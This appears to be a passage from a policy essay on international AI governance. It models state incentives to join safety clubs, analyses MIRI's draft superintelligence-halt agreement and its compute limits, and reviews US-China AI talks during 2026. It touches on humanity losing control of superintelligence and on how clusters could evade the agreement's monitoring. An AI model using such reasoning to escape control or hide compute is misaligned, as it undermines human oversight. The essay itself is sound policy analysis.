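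Legitimacy matters even to a government that cares only about incentives. Suppose a government loses 0.6 in domestic support by obeying foreigners' rules. In the ten-state example without a rival supplier, it would then join only after six other states had joined, instead of five. Giving it a vote on the rules might be a less expensive way to remove that loss than offsetting it with an extra shipment of chips.

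Dodge and Hochberg reject broad agreements. They expect American law to hold American companies to any treaty while the Chinese government helps its own companies cheat, and they see no workable way to verify compliance. They want the United States to deny its adversaries chips, cloud access and manufacturing technology, and to develop AI as fast as it can. Their examples, Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's poor record on arms control, show that some states cheat, but that is a reason to set the compliance condition carefully. Their alternative does nothing about an accident in a Chinese laboratory, and it would leave the United States facing an unregulated rival once the controls stopped working.

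A better reply is that universal membership doesn't guarantee coverage either, as the UN's framework convention on climate change showed. Ryan recalls that a decade of talks on verifying the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. He takes this as a reason to start work on verification early, but it is also a reason for a smaller group to start without waiting for the rest. WAICO has the same gap in coverage as its American counterpart, since it includes none of the governments that regulate OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

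The legitimacy objection is much weaker against a club that any state can join by meeting published conditions. Belfield's and Trager's proposals are designed to create that kind of club, although the founding members would still write the first rules. The objection applies more strongly to Amodei's coalition because adversaries would lose access for being adversaries. A club could also address some shared risks by giving outsiders its testing methods without admitting them.

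## What would bind the founding states and their main rival

A state that already makes its own chips and models gains nothing from a club's offer to share them. The sixth premise of the case for a club is that incentives can influence the states whose conduct matters most, mainly the United States and China. The United States would supply most of the benefits, and China is building its own chips and models.

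In the ten-state example, suppose one state would lose 12 instead of 5 by meeting its obligations, because its companies lead the field and lose the most by slowing down. In the full club, it would gain 2 from its own safety programme and 5.4 from membership. The total of 7.4 is less than 12, so it stays out. If it also supplies the chips and models that make up the membership benefit, it has them whether or not it joins. It would then gain only 2 by joining, which is 10 less than it would lose.

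### What could move a state that has the technology

The most promising inducement is restraint by the state's main rival. Suppose that 7 of the 12 that the state would lose by joining is ground lost to that rival. If the rival accepts the same limits, the loss falls to 5. The rival's safety programme is also worth 2 to the state, which counts as a gain from joining if the rival would otherwise drop the programme. The state then gains 4 and loses 5, so it is only 1 short of breaking even. Each of the two leaders can withhold its own restraint from the other, so restraint gives them a reason to join, as access to chips does in a club for followers.

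Markets and influence might provide the remaining incentive. A state that writes the safety standards can expect other countries to buy technology that meets them. In May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of the talks with China that the United States would put in its own best practices and values "and then roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. But a government can also gain influence through an agreement that imposes few obligations on its own companies, as Pax Silica shows.

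Domestic pressure makes the obligations easier to accept, because a government that is going to regulate its developers anyway gives up little by promising other countries that it will. There is some pressure of this kind in the United States, though its supporters are far from a majority in Congress. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that in November Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that humanity could lose control of superintelligence. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared it and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

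The last possible motive is fear of an accident at home. A government that values its own safety programme at 3 instead of 2 no longer has a shortfall once its rival agrees to match the programme. A government that values it at more than 12 will restrain its developers whatever the rival does. Fear could also rise quickly after a disaster, which is a reason to draft agreements now, even if no government would sign them yet.

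### Restraint between equals and a club for followers

In a club for followers, the suppliers set conditions and can cut off a member that breaks them. As equals, the founding states and their main rival would have to write the rules together, and each could punish cheating mainly by starting to race again. That threat is believable because neither would want to restrain itself alone, but it works only if each side can detect cheating quickly.

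Suppose that the other motives add 3 to what a leader gains from the agreement, so that each leader is 2 a year better off than with no agreement. A leader that cheats in secret saves the 5 that its programme costs and gains ground on its rival worth 7, but loses the 2 that the programme was worth to it. It therefore gains 10 a year until the rival notices and the agreement collapses. If that takes a year, the cheat is worse off only after five more years without the agreement. If it takes three months, the cheat gains 2.5 and is worse off after another 15 months. Two governments that expect a decisive result within a few years would therefore need to detect cheating very quickly.

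The leaders could combine the two arrangements by first agreeing on limits for each other, then jointly offering chips and services to states that accept similar limits. This would remove the rival supplier that made followers hard to recruit. In the ten-state example, a rival's offer worth 2.4 raised the number of members needed to attract another state from five to nine. That number falls back to five if the rival joins the regime. Coe and Vaynman argue that the superpowers did something similar with nuclear weapons, each restraining its own allies because the other did too. However, followers may resent rules that two governments wrote for everyone, and each leader will be tempted to make exceptions for its friends.

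### The agreement drafted at MIRI

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) worked out a combined arrangement in detail in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would stop every country from developing superintelligence until researchers had shown how to do it safely, which might take decades. People could keep using existing AI, and developers could still build narrow systems such as those for self-driving cars.

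The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement. Other states with significant power or leverage over AI could join the council later, but Scher and colleagues want to keep it small so that it can change the rules quickly. The draft sorts new training runs by the number of operations they use:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is prohibited.
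- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need approval and inspectors monitor the work.
- Below 10²², developers need no permission.

These limits are strict. They make training illegal at 10²⁴ operations, the point at which Trager and colleagues suggested requiring developers to have a licence. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about four times that many operations, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B about five times.

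To enforce the limits, members would find existing AI chips, track new ones and move large groups of them to monitored sites. They would search for hidden chips using sales records, electricity use, intelligence and whistleblowers. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips together outside a monitored site, which would have cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, 16 H100s would take less than three weeks to perform 10²² operations but about five years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with a single cluster of this size could therefore carry out a run that needed approval without seeking it, but would struggle to complete a prohibited one.

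The draft also bans research on better general-purpose AI, because such research lets developers reach the same level of ability with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number needed falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in three years a developer could do with 10²⁴ operations what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ today, which is more than OpenAI used for GPT-4 by Belfield's figure. Members would check compliance with the ban through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

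In a follow-up post, the MIRI Technical Governance Team explains that states outside the agreement could not buy advanced chips or the machines that make them, and that members would ban imports of their AI services. A state that joined would get access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work, and poorer members would get technical help and a contribution to their costs. Because the founders would pay for much of the early monitoring, joining would be cheaper for small countries that came in later.

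Any state that made a credible attempt at superintelligence would face sanctions, then cyberattacks, and finally the seizure or disabling of its hardware. A member could withdraw, but it would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters and would remain subject to the same measures afterwards. On paper, this would prevent a member from escaping the restrictions by withdrawing, as North Korea did with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

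### Objections to the draft

Scher and colleagues concede that neither superpower wants the agreement, since in mid-2025 the United States and China were not worried enough about superintelligence to stop developing AI. But they believe that leaders would act if they understood the danger, because even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify a halt. In the meantime, governments could start with less demanding steps that build confidence and make AI projects more transparent. This answer relies on fear to motivate the founders. The chips and computing clusters in the draft agreement are rewards for everyone else, so they do little to support the sixth premise.

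The burden also falls unevenly because, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, the United States would give up its lead. They estimate that if it paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A government that expects AI to improve itself rapidly might consider a six-month lead decisive, even if it may seem little to give up in return for matching Chinese restraint.

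A second objection is that somebody outside the agreement could build superintelligence while the members held back. Scher and colleagues think that if the two leaders halted without wider enforcement, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The MIRI team replies that a coalition of the United States, China and their close allies would control nearly everything needed to make advanced chips. Chips also wear out and become obsolete, so outsiders' stocks would shrink.

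That answer is good for large training runs on current methods, but weaker if outsiders keep improving their algorithms. The team accepts that this could happen but expects it to take many years. The team also cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can deal with states that pursue forbidden technology. North Korea is a weak example because it built nuclear weapons despite crippling sanctions, and the draft can succeed only if nobody ever builds superintelligence.

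The threat of force is also much less believable against the founders. The members might disable a data centre in a small country, but attacking one in China or the United States could start a war between nuclear powers. Scher and colleagues also discuss the risk that a state with many chips could break the agreement and reach superintelligence before others had time to respond. If members destroyed their chips and chip factories, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild them. The draft agreement lets members keep both because destroying them would deprive people of too much useful AI. It relies instead on good inspection and members' willingness to act.

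Scher and colleagues expect each superpower to assume that the other is hiding chips, so the draft agreement lets both use their own intelligence agencies as well as the agreement's inspectors. At first, the inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips, and neither government has offered anything like that.

Other critics fear that tracking researchers and centralising AI hardware would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues answer that the alternative is worse, because if a company built a controllable superintelligence, perhaps only one to ten people might end up in charge of it. This argument is less convincing if superintelligence is decades away, because the surveillance would then begin long before the danger it is meant to prevent.

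Finally, limits on training may not be enough if developers can make a model more capable by giving it more computing power when it runs. Scher and colleagues see early signs of this and say their proposed agreement would probably be sufficient only if governments adopted it soon.

### The United States and China at the end of 2026

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. The two governments discussed AI again in 2026 but have so far agreed on very little that would restrain how either develops it. In May 2026, Bessent said he doubted there would be talks if China were leading the AI race. On the day of the September summit in Washington, Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quoted President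 Trump on AI: "I want to leave it exactly where it is." He added that this was China's position too.

At the summit, the U.S. and Chinese governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to establish a channel for reporting incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel. But Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

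The channel had made little visible progress by November. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said the governments were establishing it and expected to share testing methods too. But when Trump and Xi met on 19 November, the two sides had agreed only in principle to explore a way of notifying each other, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. In its account of the meeting, China called for more coordination on AI safety and for keeping the technology under human control. The account did not mention American chip controls, although three days earlier the United States had tightened them and China had threatened countermeasures.

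The day after the meeting, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, which sounded like a firmer result. VOA found no such agreement in the written statements from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how such an agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it. The governments would also have to decide what counts as a major operation. The understanding could still reduce the risk of accidental war, but it does not limit how either country trains its models.

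Trump also rejected international rules at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. He called AI "almost completely good" with "some bad elements" that needed care. Interfax-Ukraine reports that he opposed any "globalist" regulation, or anything that might control or hold back the technology, and said the United States would not allow it. This makes it hard to imagine his government founding a club with an international inspectorate, but it does not rule out a bilateral deal with China, which he might not regard as globalist.

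Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit of large economies near Miami, which TASR's *Trump nevie, či bude Putin na nadchádzajúcom summite G20 v Miami* (2026) dates to 14 and 15 December. On 4 December, Trump said he expected China to be represented, according to Sputnik Türkiye's *Trump* (2026). The meeting is still to come, so it has added nothing to the earlier agreements.

These measures do not test the sixth premise, because neither government has to give up much. A warning about a runaway AI system helps the country that receives it and may save the sender from a dangerous misunderstanding. The talks could still help prepare for later limits, because officials who exchange testing methods learn what the other side can measure, and they would need to know that before they could verify any limit.

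### The call to pace the frontier

Some of the companies that such limits would bind have asked for more than their government has offered. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay Amodei published in September 2026, proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the aim and promised to match that commitment. Elon Musk also endorsed the essay.

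Each step Amodei lists is harder than the one before. A company can admit evaluators by itself, but if it slows down alone, it falls behind its competitors, which is the same problem a founding state faces. If American companies coordinated, they could still fall behind Chinese ones, so the second step depends partly on the third.

The essay makes American restraint somewhat more plausible, because a government faces less resistance to rules that its leading companies have requested. Evaluators inside the companies could also gather some of the evidence a foreign government would want. But China would have little reason to rely on evaluators whom American companies had chosen, and a voluntary promise can lapse when a competitor pulls ahead.

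### Chips for China as a concession

Neither the United States nor China has proposed a deal in which China would get better chips in exchange for accepting safety obligations that inspectors could verify. Current American chip controls do not depend on how China regulates its developers.

The main argument for an exchange is that it would give China a way to end the penalty of American chip restrictions, which it doesn't have now. Chinese companies still seek access to restricted American chips through foreign data centres, so the best ones must be worth something to them. The chips could also offset an imbalance in any agreement on limits, since a state that is behind may feel that a freeze locks in its rival's lead.

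To bring China in, the United States would probably have to both offer it better chips and limit its own developers. Suppose that access to the chips is worth 4 to China. Safety obligations would impose a burden of 6 if American developers remained free to race, but only 3 if they accepted the same limits. Those American limits would also make China safer, a benefit worth 2. China would then reject chips alone (4 against 6) or matching limits alone (2 against 3), but accept the two together (6 against 3).

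The first objection to the exchange is that Chinese companies have ordered few H200s, so the United States would have to offer more advanced chips, which would also be more dangerous if the agreement failed. China also has good reason to doubt that supplies would continue after the new restrictions of November. It might take the chips while it could get them and keep building its own industry.

American officials also see their country's AI lead as protection. Bessent called it the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using, according to The Straits Times. On this view, selling China better chips would weaken a defence that works today in return for inspections that might not work. The argument is reasonable as long as the lead lasts, but the lead does not protect anyone from an accident in an American laboratory or from a Chinese developer that cuts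 corners to catch up.

A limit on training, like the one in the MIRI draft, would make the sale less dangerous. Chinese companies could use the extra chips to serve more customers but not to train a larger model, provided inspectors could tell the two uses apart. The extra chips would still be dangerous if China broke the agreement, because it could train a large model sooner. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, 10,000 H100s take more than nine months to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, which gives other countries time to notice and respond, while 100,000 take about a month.

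The order of the exchange therefore matters. If the United States delivered the chips first, it would have only a promise in return and would shorten its warning time. It would be safer if both countries accepted limits and inspectors first, and the chips followed in small instalments to monitored sites. China would then bear more of the early risk, because it would have opened its data centres before receiving much in return. Inspecting American data centres at the same time would be the most convincing compensation, but the United States has shown no willingness to allow this.
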